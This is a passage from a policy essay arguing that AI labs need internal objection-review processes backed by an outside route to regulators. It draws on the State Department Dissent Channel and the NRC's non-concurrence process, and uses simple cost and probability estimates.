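A company might use a good process to make critics feel heard while it carries on as before. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when leaks were increasing across the government. One senior official said of dissent, "We want to keep it in the house." Diplomats normally get an answer within 60 days, but the Project On Government Oversight found that the answer often just repeats existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to criticise American strategy in Iraq, learned long afterwards that officials had seen merit in his memo, but not enough to stop a strategy already under way.

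Harrison reports wide agreement among NRC managers that the agency would keep its two processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views. That may be good for morale, but someone who fears an accident wants more than a chance to express a view. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, raises the related concern that a system for reporting misconduct may create a false impression that a company follows the rules.

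Publishing the outcomes of internal reviews would make it easier to spot a review process that doesn't work. Suppose a lab reviews 50 objections and changes nothing. If one objection in ten typically deserves a change, the chance that none of the 50 did is about half a percent. Either the lab's staff raise unusually weak objections or the reviews are not working. An outside evaluator could find out which by checking a random sample of the files.

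### Would they leak secrets or slow the company down?

Outside advice and inspection create more chances for dangerous details, such as those in Mara's test logs, to leak. But most people in the improved process would not need the logs. The three reviewers could study the logs inside the company, the directors could read the shared page, and an outside expert could hear only the general question. If a security officer removed something from the page, Mara should see the new version and be able to object, because removing the 14 percent figure, for example, would protect the company's reputation more than the power grid.

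Reviews also take time, which is scarce at a company in a race, but a lab could spare it. The NRC received about 18 formal objections a year when it had around 3,700 staff, or about one for every 200 people. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get 25 a year. If three reviewers spent a week on each, the reviews would take 375 working days in total, less than two full-time staff work in a year. A lab that changes its models every few months might get several times as many objections, but it could still provide enough reviewers.

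Delaying a release could be far more expensive than the reviewers' time. The company can limit delay by starting the review while the team is still preparing the release, and by postponing the release only when the possible harm is severe. Harrison's interviewees similarly wanted the NRC to match the effort to the importance of the issue. The NRC also refuses to reconsider an objection without significant new information, which stops one employee from blocking a project indefinitely.

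Some delays would remain, and a careful company might fall behind a careless one. A law requiring every lab to hold such reviews would remove much of that disadvantage, except against competitors in countries without the law.

### Why the internal channel needs an outside route

A company has more reason to run its internal channel well if staff can go elsewhere when it fails. Under the NRC's directive, employees keep the right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress whether or not they use the internal process.

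Suppose a company loses 2 units in time and delay from a fair review, and 20 from a public dispute. If staff have no way to go outside, the company loses nothing by ignoring them. If a quarter of those it ignores go outside, it loses an average of 5 units per ignored concern. A review reduces that loss only if it makes people less likely to go outside. If 5 percent still do so after a fair review, the average loss falls to 3 units, including the review itself. If a quarter still do so, the loss rises to 7, and the company would do better to skip the review.

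This is an argument for making the outside route easiest to use when the internal one has failed, for example when the company misses its deadline or leaves out the author's text. Staff would still need a way to go straight outside if the danger was imminent or the person in charge of the channel was part of the problem. The outside recipient should also be able to judge the dispute. A lab could name a regulator or an independent evaluator in advance and promise to send it the shared page if the author asked.

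Outside scrutiny can also change how people write. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested non-concurrences filed by staff at the NRC, which was revising 47 regulations. Managers who know that a legislator may read an objection have more reason to answer it properly. But Chas Freeman, a former ambassador, told POGO that on sensitive subjects people sometimes "won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out". A lab could reduce that problem by telling staff before they write who might read their objections, and by letting them decide whether their names are shared outside the company.
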